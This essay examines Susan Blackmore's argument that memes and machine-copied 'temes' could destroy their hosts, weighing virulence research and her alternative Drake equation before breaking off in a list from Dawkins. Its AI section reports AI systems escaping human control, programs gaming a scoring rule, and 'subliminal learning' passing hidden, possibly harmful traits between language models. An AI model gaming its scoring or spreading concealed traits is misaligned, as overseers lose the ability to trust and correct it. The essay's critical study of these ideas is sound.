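# Susan Blackmore's "Dangerous Memes": could new replicators destroy the civilizations that create them?

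## Genes, memes and temes: the three replicators in Blackmore's argument

Susan Blackmore, born in 1951, is a psychologist and visiting professor at the University of Plymouth. She began her career studying telepathy and out-of-body experiences. According to her *Short Bio*, she left parapsychology after failing to find convincing evidence for the paranormal. She is best known for *The Meme Machine* (1999), a book about how culture evolves.

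Blackmore argues in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans Let Loose* that a species which becomes able to copy behaviour starts a new kind of evolution on its planet, one that nobody controls and that may destroy the species. She calls any such species Pandoran, after the woman in Greek myth whose box released the world's evils. Humans are Earth's Pandorans, and she thinks our technology is now starting a third kind of evolution, after the biological and the cultural. The chapter is on pages 297–318 of Steven Dick and Mark Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), which NASA published as SP-2009-4802. A note on the draft on her website gives its submission date as December 2007, and she presented the same ideas at the TED conference in February 2008. Zuckerman's notes on the talk, *ted2008 memes and temes* (2008), already include her equation for counting civilizations.

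### The evolutionary algorithm

Blackmore builds on universal Darwinism, the idea that natural selection is a general process and life on Earth is one example of it. Information is copied with small variations, and only some of the copies last long enough to be copied again. Those copies pass on whatever helped them last, so after many rounds the surviving copies fit their surroundings better than the early ones did, without anyone designing them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this process an algorithm, a mechanical procedure that needs no understanding to run.

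Blackmore argues that design must appear wherever there is copying, variation and selection, which lets her reason about planets nobody has seen. But design accumulates only if copying is accurate enough to preserve an advantage for more than a round or two, and much of the dispute over culture is about whether human imitation is that accurate.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins and his book *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins called the information that goes through this cycle the replicator. Blackmore admits that the name is misleading, and thinks "replicatee" might be better, because something else copies the replicator, as the machinery of a cell copies genes. In Dawkins's terms, a vehicle is a body or product that a replicator's information builds and that carries and protects it. An oak or a dog is a vehicle for genes. It lives and dies without being copied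 directly, while the genetic information passes to the next generation.

Dawkins also proposed three qualities of a good replicator: fidelity (how accurate the copying is), fecundity (how many copies result) and longevity (how long each copy lasts). Blackmore uses them to compare speech with writing, and writing with computers.

"Selfish" is the most easily misunderstood word in Blackmore's argument. She states explicitly in her chapter that genes, memes and temes have no plans, desires or intentions. She means only that information that can multiply will do so when conditions allow, whatever the effect on anything else. In an abstract for the Cybernetics Society's *30th Annual Conference*, she gave the example of suicide bombing, which spreads through publicity although it kills the people who carry it out. Harm to the carrier slows the copying only if it stops the carrier from passing the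 information on.

Her TED talk was looser, and a blog post, Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008), mocked it for giving temes a personality and drives. The post also objected to her remark that people only seem to have created the Internet. The disclaimer answers the complaint about drives. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about causes, because engineers did build the Internet for reasons of their own, and any history of it has to include those reasons. Blackmore needs the narrower claim that designers' intentions do not determine which designs spread over the long run.

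### Memes, and who benefits from them

A meme is whatever people copy from one another by imitation, such as a word, a skill, a song or a technology. Captioned pictures on the Internet are only a tiny share of memes in this sense. The definition is so wide that Blackmore considers the existence of memes settled, since denying it would mean denying that people ever copy anything. She thinks the open question is whether treating culture as a set of replicators is useful. That fits the word's original purpose. As Aunger points out, Dawkins introduced memes as an example of a second replicator, to show that Darwinian replication is not limited to genes, rather than to found a new field.

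Meme theory makes a substantive claim about who benefits from cultural evolution. William Benzon, on his blog New Savanna (2017), identifies the core of Dawkins's contribution as the claim that the direct beneficiary is some cultural entity and not any human being, even though that entity depends on humans to exist. Most accounts hold instead that people evolved the capacity for culture because it helped them to survive and reproduce, and that genetic advantage still sets the limits. The biologist E. O. Wilson described genes as keeping culture "on a leash". Blackmore agrees with Dawkins and goes further. In *The Meme Machine* she argued that once our ancestors could imitate, the memes around them changed which genes did well, favouring bigger brains that were better at copying. She calls this memetic drive. On her view, language began as a parasite on its hosts and only later became their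 partner.

There is some evidence, though not much, that culture can spread without benefiting anyone. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, relies on work by Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry on Europe's witch persecutions, which killed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. Hofhuis and Boudry examined who gained from the mass trials in the German city of Trier. The persecutors did not profit, the trials were slow and costly, and contemporaries described misery on all sides. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that beliefs about witchcraft had evolved in ways that kept the persecutions going without substantially helping anyone. The persecutions are a real case of the pattern Blackmore describes, but they can't be used to choose between her theory and its rivals, because people who see culture as an adaptation also accept that some of it is harmful.

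### Why technology needed its own word

For years Blackmore resisted using a separate term for technological memes. She used "meme" for anything that passes between people, or between people and artefacts such as books and computers. She had often wondered whether websites were different in kind from songs, but she had found no principled way to separate them and thought a false distinction was worse than none. She reconsidered when she was invited to write about memes in the cosmos.

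A replicator evolves together with the machinery that copies it, as DNA has with the cell, so a new replicator needs new machinery. Blackmore proposes that this machinery comes from the vehicles of the previous replicator. Genes built animals as their vehicles. One of those animals, an upright ape, began to imitate sounds and actions, and its brain, hands and voice became the copying machinery for memes. People then filled the world with vehicles for memes, products such as computers that store and carry them. If those products begin to copy, vary and select information without us, they will have become the copying machinery for a third replicator, which Blackmore named "temes", short for technological memes. She also calls genes R1, memes R2 and temes R3.

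Blackmore does not expect a sharp transition from one replicator to the next. The table below follows the sequence in the chapter and in her *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* (2009), a short essay for the website Edge.

| Stage | What improved | Who or what copies | Who or what varies | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, from about 5,000 years ago | Longevity | Human hands | People | People |
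| Printing | Fidelity and fecundity | Presses | People | People |
| Digital recording and networks | All three | Machines | People | People |
| Search engines and text-combining software | Speed and scale | Machines | Mostly people | People and, increasingly, software |
| A complete teme machine (still to come in 2009) | – | Machines | Machines | Machines |

Blackmore argued that search engines shift some selection from people to machines. A person still types the query, but earlier searches and other stored information determine which pages come back. Her example of variation was websites that assembled new essays from pieces of old ones. Copying, variation and selection still happened in different places, however. Living things carry their copying machinery inside them, unlike books, which need a separate printing press. She expected future teme machines to carry theirs too.

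Blackmore's threshold for calling something a teme changed during these years. In her account of the TED talk, *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, the information that books, phones and computers copy already counts as the beginning of the third replicator, and Earth has "plenty of temes". In the Edge essay, a new replicator has truly arrived only once machines do all the copying, varying and selecting. A printed novel meets the first test but not the second. The stricter test is much better, because without it "teme" just means a meme in a machine.

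### The recipe and the pudding

One of the oldest complaints about memes is that they have no clear division between replicator and vehicle, like that between gene and body. Blackmore responds with the example of Frederick, who botches a figgy pudding made from a written recipe. If he gives Frances the recipe, she can make a good pudding, because his mistakes aren't in the instructions. But if she learns by watching him pick the figs, whip up the mixture and set the oven, she may copy his errors too. She is then copying the making of the pudding directly instead of the instructions for it, so recipe and pudding are no longer separate.

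Copying instructions works better than copying products, for reasons that follow from Dawkins's three marks. One set of instructions can yield many products, and damage to one product isn't passed on to the others. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore gives her own hand as an example. She was born with two fingers joined and others unusually short, but her children's hands are normal because she passed on genes, not the shape of her hand. Living things have reproduced this way for a long time. Blackmore thinks culture, which is at most a few million years old, is still moving towards copying instructions. For example, people who like a friend's table usually buy another from the same production line instead of building a copy, and listeners download a music file instead of singing back what they heard.

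This also weakens the charge that cultural evolution is "Lamarckian", meaning that it passes on characteristics acquired during life. The charge assumes that instructions are separate from the product they build. Gossip has no separate product, like a body, whose acquired changes could pass back into the instructions. Accuracy is still a problem, because when people copy the performance itself, they also copy its errors, and enough errors would undo whatever selection had achieved.

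### Are they replicators at all?

Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, whose theory of cultural evolution Blackmore considers closest to her own, say that cultural variants are not replicators. In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), they reject the idea that culture must divide into tiny, independent, gene-like bits that people copy faithfully, and they find cultural variants only loosely analogous to genes. They also hold that culture is an adaptation, and so is still constrained by genes.

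Blackmore replies that these critics have replaced her definition with a narrower one. Nothing in "that which is imitated" requires memes to be small or discrete. Some are discrete and some aren't, and the accuracy of copying varies too. For example, people reproduce printed text almost perfectly but gestures rather badly. Dawkins also didn't base his case on memes being like genes. Both are supposed to be examples of replicators, so we should expect them to work differently, especially since genes have had some four billion years to develop and memes hardly any time.

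This is fair as a point about definitions, but if a meme is anything people imitate, however roughly, then calling something a meme no longer shows that it replicates well enough for selection to build on. Blackmore writes in her chapter that early humans had to imitate "well enough" before the new evolution could start. Deciding whether a given part of culture meets that standard requires evidence, and she concedes in the same chapter that there was no thriving science of memetics to supply it.

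The philosopher John Wilkins, a former enthusiast for memes, responded in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009) to a *New Scientist* article in which Blackmore had presented the third replicator to a wider public. He argued that evolution does not require replicators with a digital code, and that culture has very few of them. Dawkins had given the example of wearing a baseball cap backwards, but no exact angle defines "backwards". Even DNA replicates nothing by itself, and Wilkins recalled a test tube of pure DNA, a smoky white goo that did nothing. In his view, the whole system evolves, including its machinery, surroundings and stages of development. He preferred to speak of "reproducers", material things that are causally connected to their parents and resemble them more than they resemble others.

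Wilkins accepted that technology could evolve if people made things that reproduce. He objected to the idea that this would be a momentous new level, since every species is already a new way for physical things to evolve. His complaint about digital codes applies much better to memes than to temes, because computer files are digital and machines copy them almost without error. But digital code may also be a poor source of useful variation. In a debate the following year, a commenter trained in linguistics and computer science argued that a program with a random error in it will usually fail to run, so it isn't obvious where such variation would come from. The commenter supposed that machines might one day produce it themselves.

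That debate took place at On the Human, an online project of the National Humanities Center, after Blackmore's essay *Temes* appeared there in August 2010. She had deliberately put the case in its strongest form, and it drew some good objections. Hans-Cees Speel, himself a memeticist, saw no third layer. He noted that institutions also do things nobody foresaw or wanted, yet are made of ordinary memes, and he saw no reason to treat technology differently. Blackmore replied that she had puzzled over this question for years before going back to first principles. She argued that a new evolutionary process needs a new means of copying, variation and selection. People still do all three in an institution, however far it slips out of control, so she counted the process as new only once computers do them.

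Alan Winfield, a roboticist, wanted a definition of temes. He said that most of what was online was ordinary human culture in digital form, and that arguing about temes might be premature until there was a technological phenomenon as distinct as culture itself. Blackmore admitted that she had never formally defined the term and offered two definitions, neither of which counts humans as machines. A teme is either "information copied, varied and selected by machine" or "the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information".

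Blackmore's two definitions of temes lead to different conclusions about a group of small robots in Winfield's Bristol laboratory, which watched and imitated one another's movements. The copies varied because the robots' senses were imperfect, each robot chose which of the observed behaviours to perform, and later imitations inherited features of earlier ones. The robots might be among the earliest autonomous teme machines by her first definition, but they are not by her second, because actions and sounds are not digital information. Blackmore asked Winfield which definition he would choose. The first seems more faithful to her theory, which is about who does the copying rather than the material.

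She also conceded that nearly everything on the Internet was there because people had made it and other people had liked it, which makes it memes. She guessed that the amount machines themselves copied, varied and selected was "tiny but growing", and asked whether any expert could measure it. So in 2010, by her own definition, the third replicator was mostly a forecast. She was still publishing on the idea in 2023, by then under the spelling "treme", which she had adopted in the hope that people would stop misspelling the word.

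### How much of this the later argument needs

In *Memes*, Dawkins quotes Nicholas Humphrey's remark that memes are living structures "not just metaphorically but technically", and Blackmore repeats it with approval. But Humphrey may have been wrong, and memes and temes may resemble genes only loosely.

The claim that memes and temes are dangerous would largely hold even if they were not replicators. It requires that practices and technologies can spread because they are good at spreading, while harming the people who spread them. Richerson and Boyd allow for this within limits, and Speel thought institutions already did it, though neither view depends on replicators. Nor does that of Wilkins, who expects anything that reproduces to evolve, and evolution does not guarantee that the hosts will benefit.

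Blackmore's argument about other planets is more open to challenge. She treats the arrival of each replicator as a distinct event that a world either gets through or does not, and her equation gives each event its own term. This requires levels to be real divisions in nature, and the step from vehicle to copying machinery has to tend to recur. The only known instances of that step are one completed case on Earth and another that had barely begun when she wrote. If Wilkins is right that new reproducers appear with every new species, there is no fixed number of levels to count. Her "must" would also weaken. People would still face dangers from what they copy and build, but the severity of those dangers would depend on the particular technology and what people did about it, and could not be worked out in advance from a general law of replicators.

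## Why a new replicator might kill its hosts

Blackmore's reasoning about danger starts from an analogy with disease. In her chapter for Dick and Lupisella, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A replicator spreads whatever it does to its hosts.
2. A new replicator is therefore much like a new parasite.
3. Parasites sometimes kill their hosts and sometimes settle into coexistence with them.
4. So each new replicator brings a danger point, when it may fail, destroy its hosts or come to live with them.

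Blackmore offers the last step as a guess. Its weak spot is the word "sometimes", because infections often kill individual hosts but rarely wipe out a species. As hosts become scarce, each infected one meets fewer others, and the infection usually dies out before the hosts do. A fungus that attacks amphibian skin is one exception. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. The fungus can live on in tolerant species, so it doesn't die out when a vulnerable one does.

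### What memes could have done to us

Blackmore lists three outcomes for R2, the second-level replicator. It may never take hold, it may spread and kill the Pandorans, or the two replicators may adapt to each other and sustain a lasting culture. R2 may fail to take hold perhaps because individuals that copy do worse than those that don't. It also needs the right environment. Following Richerson and Boyd, Blackmore says imitation is an advantage only when conditions change at a moderate rate and learning alone is difficult. If conditions change slowly, genes can keep up, and if they change fast, each animal does better to learn for itself. R2 might appear and die out many times on one planet.

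Blackmore suggests three ways R2 could kill its hosts. Copying might take so much energy that it exhausts the species' resources. The copied behaviour might itself be lethal. Or R2 might turn its hosts into better copiers, and the changes to their bodies might kill them.

The Fore people of Papua New Guinea provide a well-documented example of lethal copied behaviour, though Blackmore does not use it. They ate dead relatives at funerals, a practice they seem to have taken up from neighbours around 1900. It spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed more than 2,500 people after researchers began counting in 1957. Victims fell ill years or decades after the funeral, so they had time to pass on the custom. A copied practice can therefore devastate a population without any benefit to explain its spread. But people can give up a practice, as the Fore did around 1960 under pressure from the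 Australian administration and missionaries, whereas they cannot give up a gene.

In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore describes experiments that suggest why people pick up such habits. Demonstrators opened a box using both useful and useless actions. When the box was transparent, chimpanzees skipped the useless actions, but children copied all of them. In another study, none of 46 bonobos copied irrelevant actions that children did copy. Blackmore thinks a second replicator would need children's indiscriminate copying to get started. Psychologists have also suggested that children copy to bond with the demonstrator. Copying everything may also be a good policy for a child surrounded by tools whose workings are hard to see.

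### Brains, births and Neanderthals

Blackmore's own example of danger is the human brain. If memetic drive happened, it placed a heavy burden on humans. In her TED talk, *Memes and "temes"*, Blackmore (2008) said that the brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy but makes up about two percent of its weight, and that large heads make birth painful and kill many babies and mothers. In the printed chapter, she concludes that acquiring memes could have killed us off.

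The burdens of a large brain are real, but researchers dispute their cause. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled the energy budget of a growing human and attributed about 60 percent of the pressure for a large brain to ecological challenges such as finding food, 30 percent to cooperation and 10 percent to competition between groups. They thought culture might have strengthened the effect, but in their model the brain's benefits make up for the energy it uses. The account of difficult births is also unsettled. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the limit on a mother's metabolism, rather than the width of her pelvis, mainly determines when human babies are born.

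Memes could have driven brain growth without nearly wiping us out. A baby whose head is too large to be born leaves no descendants, so selection against further growth becomes stronger as heads get bigger. Blackmore also describes an arms race, with selection on genes favouring smaller brains that need less energy. Brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and in that time our ancestors spread out of Africa and across much of Asia and Europe. I think the brain is good evidence that a new way of life can place a heavy burden on those who adopt it, but it doesn't do much to show that our ancestors nearly died out.

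Blackmore also concedes in *Gene and Meme* that the earliest memes would probably not have survived unless they helped their carriers biologically. This seems right, but it fits poorly with the idea that a replicator is dangerous as soon as it appears. Most of the harmful memes would have come later, once people depended on copying and could not easily give it up.

She also speculates that Neanderthals and other relatives of ours began the same transformation. They may have died out because their heads grew too large for safe birth, because they copied dangerous traditions, or because they competed with our ancestors and lost. Large heads are an unlikely explanation, since Neanderthals had brains about as big as ours and lasted for several hundred thousand years, longer than our own species has. No evidence points to a fatal tradition. Competition remains a serious hypothesis, but neither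 it nor its rivals require a second replicator. Krist Vaesen and colleagues showed in 2019 that inbreeding and bad luck in very small populations might have been enough to cause the extinction. Neanderthals also interbred with our ancestors, and most people alive today carry some of their DNA. Blackmore calls the idea "no more than speculation", and later findings have added little support for it.

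### What research on virulence supports

The parasite analogy can be tested better than the history. In her TED talk, Blackmore said that parasites can begin dangerous but then adapt until both sides live in symbiosis. Biologists once thought that parasites generally evolve towards harmlessness. Most abandoned this as a general rule after Roy Anderson and Robert May showed in the early 1980s why it need not happen. A standard version of their model gives the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population with no immunity:

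R₀ = β / (μ + α + γ)

Here β is the rate at which the host infects others, μ its ordinary death rate, α the extra death rate from the disease (its virulence) and γ the rate of recovery. Selection would push α to zero if virulence did not help the parasite spread, but a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often infects more others. Suppose β grows with the square root of α. Then R₀ is greatest when α = μ + γ, so the most successful parasite does some harm, and it does more when its hosts would soon die or recover anyway.

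Australia's rabbits are an example. The government released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control them, and the first strain killed almost every rabbit it infected. Within a few years less deadly strains had taken over, though most of these still killed well over half. The rabbits then evolved resistance, and by the 1990s some strains had again become extremely lethal to rabbits that lacked it. The virus and the rabbits kept adapting to each other for decades without settling into a stable, harmless coexistence.

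Blackmore's more specific claim is that parasites are more harmful when they spread horizontally, between unrelated hosts, than when they spread vertically, from parent to offspring. This reasoning is sound, because a parasite that can reach new hosts only through its host's offspring does badly if the host has none. Sharon Messenger, Ian Molineux and James Bull tested the claim in 1999 with a virus that infects bacteria and slows their growth without killing them. They let some lines of the virus infect new cells every day and others only every eighth day. Between those days, the virus in the second group could pass only from a dividing cell to its daughters. The lines with daily infection evolved to be more harmful and to produce more virus.

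Blackmore's claim has important exceptions. Some *Wolbachia* bacteria pass from mother insects to their eggs and kill the male offspring, because males can't transmit them. Common colds spread between strangers and are mild. Miguel Acevedo and colleagues pooled 29 studies in 2019 and found good support for the idea that parasites that multiply faster do more harm and spread more, but they had too little data to test the direct link between harm and transmission. The evidence supports Blackmore's claim as a tendency, but it isn't enough to predict how dangerous a particular parasite will be.

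Blackmore thinks early memes passed mostly within families, which may help explain why we survived, and that transmission between peers has since made memes more dangerous. There is some support for the claim about families. In 1986 Barry Hewlett and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza reported that Aka foragers in central Africa had learned about 80 percent of their practical skills from their parents, although later work found that forager children also learn a great deal from one another. The claim about peers is weaker, because faster copying between peers also spreads remedies, such as vaccination, contraception and news that a custom is killing people.

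### Would selection spare the only hosts there are?

A replicator could kill all its hosts even while it still needs them, because selection favours a less harmful variant only if it leaves more copies now than more harmful ones do. Whether it does depends on who suffers the harm.

A practice that quickly kills its followers loses ground to practices that don't. But if a practice damages something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere, its followers suffer no more than anyone else, so it can keep spreading until the damage reaches everybody. Selection among many planets might solve the problem, because the inhabitants of ruined planets would send out no successors, while those of well-kept planets might. With only one planet, selection can't operate at that level.

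In a 2006 experiment, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew bacteria and a virus that kills them in many small wells, and used a robot to carry samples between wells. When the robot moved samples only between neighbouring wells, viruses that used up their hosts slowly did well, because faster ones used up their local hosts and died out with them. When samples could travel anywhere, the faster viruses won. Human societies used to be more like the first setup, but global trade and communications have made them more like the second. So I think Blackmore is right that a replicator's dependence on its hosts gives them limited protection, although she gives a different reason.

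Unlike viruses, people can notice that a shared resource is failing and make rules to protect it. For example, they phased out most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer before the damage became catastrophic. Blackmore would say that these rules are memes too, and by her definition they are. But then some memes restrain the harm that others do, and the parasite analogy doesn't show whether that restraint will succeed.

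### Six outcomes for the third replicator

Blackmore gives a table of what she describes as some of the more obvious possibilities for R3. The outcomes and survivors below are hers, and the last column condenses her explanations.

| | Outcome | Replicators left | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R3 wipes out all of R1, R2 and R3 | 0 | Overuse of resources, drastic climate change, nuclear or other accidents |
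| 2 | R3 kills R2 and its Pandorans; the rest of R1 survives | R1 | Other life survives and evolution can start again |
| 3 | R3 wipes out R2, but still survives | R1, R3 | Machines that repair and copy themselves change the planet |
| 4 | R3 emerges and coevolves along with R1 and R2 | R1, R2, R3 | A stable symbiosis |
| 5 | R3 machines merge with R2 machines | R1, R2/3 | Neural implants, prostheses and artificial creatures |
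| 6 | R4 emerges from R3 | ? | A culture copies itself onto other planets |

Blackmore describes several outcomes, only some of which would leave a planet silent. Before publication, she changed the one in which machines outlive people. In the 2007 draft on her website, R3 wipes out R1 as well, so that only R3 remains and "all the rest of life dies out". In the NASA version, only R2 and the Pandorans disappear. The printed version fits better with her view that, on Earth, other life is more likely to survive the death of people than to die with them, because bacteria and insects are so widespread and resilient.

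Climate change and nuclear war are real dangers, but we can explain them without temes. People burned coal and oil for heat, transport and industry long before digital networks existed, and each user gained while everyone shared the damage. The United States built and used atomic bombs in 1945, and other governments copied them with the help of spies and physicists. By Blackmore's definitions, those were memes. The machine evolution that she conceded in 2010 was "tiny" can't have caused two centuries of carbon emissions. These are examples of the danger from R2, which she had placed mostly in our past.

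Temes would explain something new if copying machinery kept expanding after people stopped wanting it to. Blackmore (2014), in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, predicted that a new evolutionary process would require enormous resources and that we couldn't withhold them without losing technologies we love. Part of this prediction has held up well. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. But companies are building data centres because they expect to profit, which is still enough to explain the growth without temes.

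### From search engines to artificial intelligence

In the same 2014 talk, Blackmore said she did not know whether any information yet went through the whole evolutionary process without people. She said we would know about such information, which she called "dark information", only through the energy and computing power it used. Its existence is therefore hard to disprove on a small scale but easier on a large one, because data-centre operators meter their machines and charge for their use.

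A year later she was much more confident. In an article for *The Guardian*, which survives on Adom Online as *It's too late to give machines ethics*, she wrote that AI "is already evolving for its own benefit – not ours". She thought Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had mistaken the threat by worrying about particular machines and their goals instead of the whole network of hardware, software and data that people keep feeding. Her main example was again the search engine, and she added that other programs can copy its results, which hardly supports her stronger conclusion.

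In *The Next Replicator*, her answer to a question from the website Edge about thinking machines, Blackmore (2015) argued that we could not insist that machines look after us, because we want what they offer too much. She compared our future to that of the mitochondrion, once a free-living bacterium and now a part of our cells that supplies them with energy. That fate is much closer to the merging and symbiosis in her table than to extinction. The comparison is also more optimistic than she may have intended. Mitochondria pass from mother to child along with the rest of the cell, so what harms one usually harms the other. People and computers don't reproduce together, so they lack that common interest.

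Blackmore held to this view in her later work. She wrote in *Replicator Power* (2017) that the process that created artificial intelligence "will not stop because we want it to". In *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI* (2018), she told an audience in Melbourne that she believed the third replicator was already emerging and evolving new kinds of intelligence, though she called this speculation. She wrote about selfish replicators again in *The new evolution* (2023), published in *New Scientist*. In *Gene and Meme* (2024), she took the spread of AI, and of systems that communicate without us, as a sign that temes were escaping human control.

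### Could temes carry on without us?

Blackmore's printed chapter contains a stricter test than any of these remarks. She imagines self-repairing computers, self-maintaining power stations and artificial systems that choose which technology to build. Once these exist, she writes, "the temes could carry on even if the Pandorans all died out".

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, meets part of this test. A user supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores the new versions, and the better ones become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It also sped up software used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on, which cut Gemini's training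 time by 1 percent.

The programs that result are temes by both of Blackmore's definitions. But people choose the problem and the scoring rule. A program survives because it scores well, and it stops being copied when someone ends the run. It might exploit a flaw in the scoring rule, a real problem in such systems, but spreading at our expense doesn't help it survive unless the rule rewards that.

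Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar point in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, where breeders can select for docility, and see no reason to assume that selfishness will result. But they agree that AI systems that reproduce and compete without supervision could be very dangerous. This seems to me a better way to put Blackmore's worry, because it makes the danger depend on who does the selecting.

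"Subliminal learning", which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in 2025, looks more like something spreading unnoticed. They gave a language model a liking for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and removed anything that looked like a reference to the trait. After training on the numbers, a second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same or a closely matched base model.

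A trait can be inherited this way without any developer intending or noticing it, which is a large part of what Blackmore means by replication. But the experiment had no selection. For a trait to evolve this way, it would have to make a model's output more likely to be used in training later models. That could happen, since developers often train models on text from other models, and a model whose answers people like will supply more of that text. A trait could then spread because people like it, or because it happens to accompany another trait they like.

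None of this is close to surviving without us. People still mine the materials, maintain power stations and the grid, and replace failed equipment. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. Software can help design chips, but it can't yet run that whole supply chain. If everyone died, most data centres would lose grid power and then run out of backup fuel, probably within days. Some solar-powered computers might last for years, but nothing would replace them when they failed.

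Temes need to pass this test only for the outcome in which machines outlive people. A technology that depends on us completely could still kill us and disappear with us, as in the first two rows of Blackmore's table. Its dependence would not protect us, because the copying would stop only after we were gone.

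## Blackmore's equation and the silence of the galaxy

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning visitors from other planets. The Fermi paradox, named after his question, is the apparent conflict between the great number and age of planets and the absence of any sign of other civilizations. Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that travellers moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years, a small fraction of its age of more than ten billion years. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping thinks Hart's figure still looks viable, and asks why self-copying machines haven't filled other galaxies as well.

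Nobody has detected a signal from another civilization or seen evidence of colonization. The lack of colonization is harder to explain than the lack of signals. We could have missed many civilizations that stayed at home, but a single one that kept spreading would have had time to reach us.

### Two equations

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia. The year before, he had pointed an 85-foot radio antenna at two nearby stars and heard nothing artificial. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy able to communicate with us:

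N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets suitable for life around each such star.
- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species whose technology sends detectable signals.
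- L is the number of years for which they send them.

The first six terms give the rate at which new civilizations appear, and multiplying that rate by their lifetime, L, gives the number that exist at any one time, N. If two cafés open in a town each year and each lasts ten years, the town will usually have about twenty. The Green Bank participants guessed that about one new civilization appeared each year, which makes N roughly equal to L in years. Their guesses for L ranged from a thousand to a hundred million years.

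Blackmore proposes her equation in the same spirit, to organize discussion and not to produce an answer. In their introduction, Dick and Lupisella call it an "alternative Drake Equation". It reads:

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L

- N is the number of intelligent civilizations in our galaxy capable of communicating with us.
- n is the number of planets in our galaxy.
- fR1 is the fraction of those planets where a first-level replicator survives.
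- fR2 is the fraction of planets with R1 where a second-level replicator survives.
- fR3 is the fraction of planets with R2 where a third-level replicator survives.
- L is the fraction of a planet's life for which a third-level replicator persists.

L has a different meaning in each equation. Drake multiplies a yearly rate by a number of years, while Blackmore multiplies a number of planets by a fraction of their lives. Zuckerman, taking notes at her talk, described her L as a lifespan, but that can't be right, because planets multiplied by years do not give a number of civilizations. One advantage of her fraction is that if a planet loses its third replicator and later evolves another, the two periods can be added together.

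Her n includes every planet, however hot, frozen or gaseous, so fR1 covers both whether a planet is suitable for life and whether life survives there. Drake's equation has separate terms for these questions, which is useful to astronomers because they have learned a lot about planets since 1961 but still know almost nothing about how often life begins.

### Replicators instead of intelligence

Blackmore's main change to Drake's equation is to remove intelligence. In her TED talk, she said that the equation had been very productive but that Drake had "concentrated on the wrong things". She argued that intelligence appears in many forms and that what matters is which replicators a planet has. By her own account, her slogan after the conference was "Don't think intelligence – think replicators!"

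Her reason is memetic drive, which would make intelligence a product of the second replicator, so the equation would not need a separate term for it. Other animals give her view some support. Crows and octopuses solve difficult problems, but neither has built up a technology over generations, so cleverness alone doesn't seem to be enough for that.

But fR2 is hard to estimate for much the same reason as fi. Biologists who think intelligence is rare point out that only one of Earth's billions of species has developed the human kind. By Blackmore's account, only one living species has become a full meme machine, while songbirds, whales and chimpanzees have only simple traditions. A species may also need a fairly capable brain before it can copy well enough to start cumulative culture. Her equation therefore depends on memetic drive, a particular theory of human evolution, and readers who reject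 that theory have little reason to prefer her equation to Drake's.

### Does contact need a third replicator?

Blackmore makes this claim more strongly in the talk than in the chapter. In the talk, she said that "it's only the third replicator that's going to reach out" by sending information and probes. In the chapter, she writes that signals detectable far from home become a serious possibility only once "the way is already paved" for a third replicator.

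Radio is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for signals from other civilizations, wrote *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck*, a chapter in the same book. He dates our powerful high-frequency transmissions, the kind our own searches could detect, to the Second World War. People designed the transmitters, chose what to broadcast and ran the stations. In 1974 Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a distant star cluster. By Blackmore's stricter definition, under which machines must do the copying, varying and selecting, Earth had no third replicator at the time, so her equation would have given our planet a zero even though we were already transmitting.

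The claim would hold under her looser definition, which counts information that machines merely copy, because broadcasting copies information by machine. But fR3 would then measure little more than whether a planet has electronics. The danger she attaches to R3 comes from machines that no longer need people to choose what they copy, and in 1950 people still chose what radio stations broadcast.

The weaker claim is more plausible, because a species that can build radio transmitters can probably build computers before long. Even on that claim, N should include planets that have radio and never go further. Better copying may also reduce the signals a planet sends into space. Shostak points out that moving television from broadcast towers to optical fibre and direct satellite transmission could make Earth much harder to detect. Fibre carries more copies more accurately, which should favour it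 on Blackmore's theory, and it leaks almost nothing into space.

Dawkins had already imagined how life on a planet might become visible from outside without a third replicator. In the last chapter of *River Out of Eden* (1995), which the Translations Project offers in Indonesian, he describes life as a "replication bomb" that may pass ten thresholds:

1. replicators;
2. phenotypes, the effects through which replicators help or harm their own copying;
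3. teams of replicators that work together;
4. bodies made of many cells;
5. fast information processing, which nerves do on Earth;
6. consciousness;
7. language;
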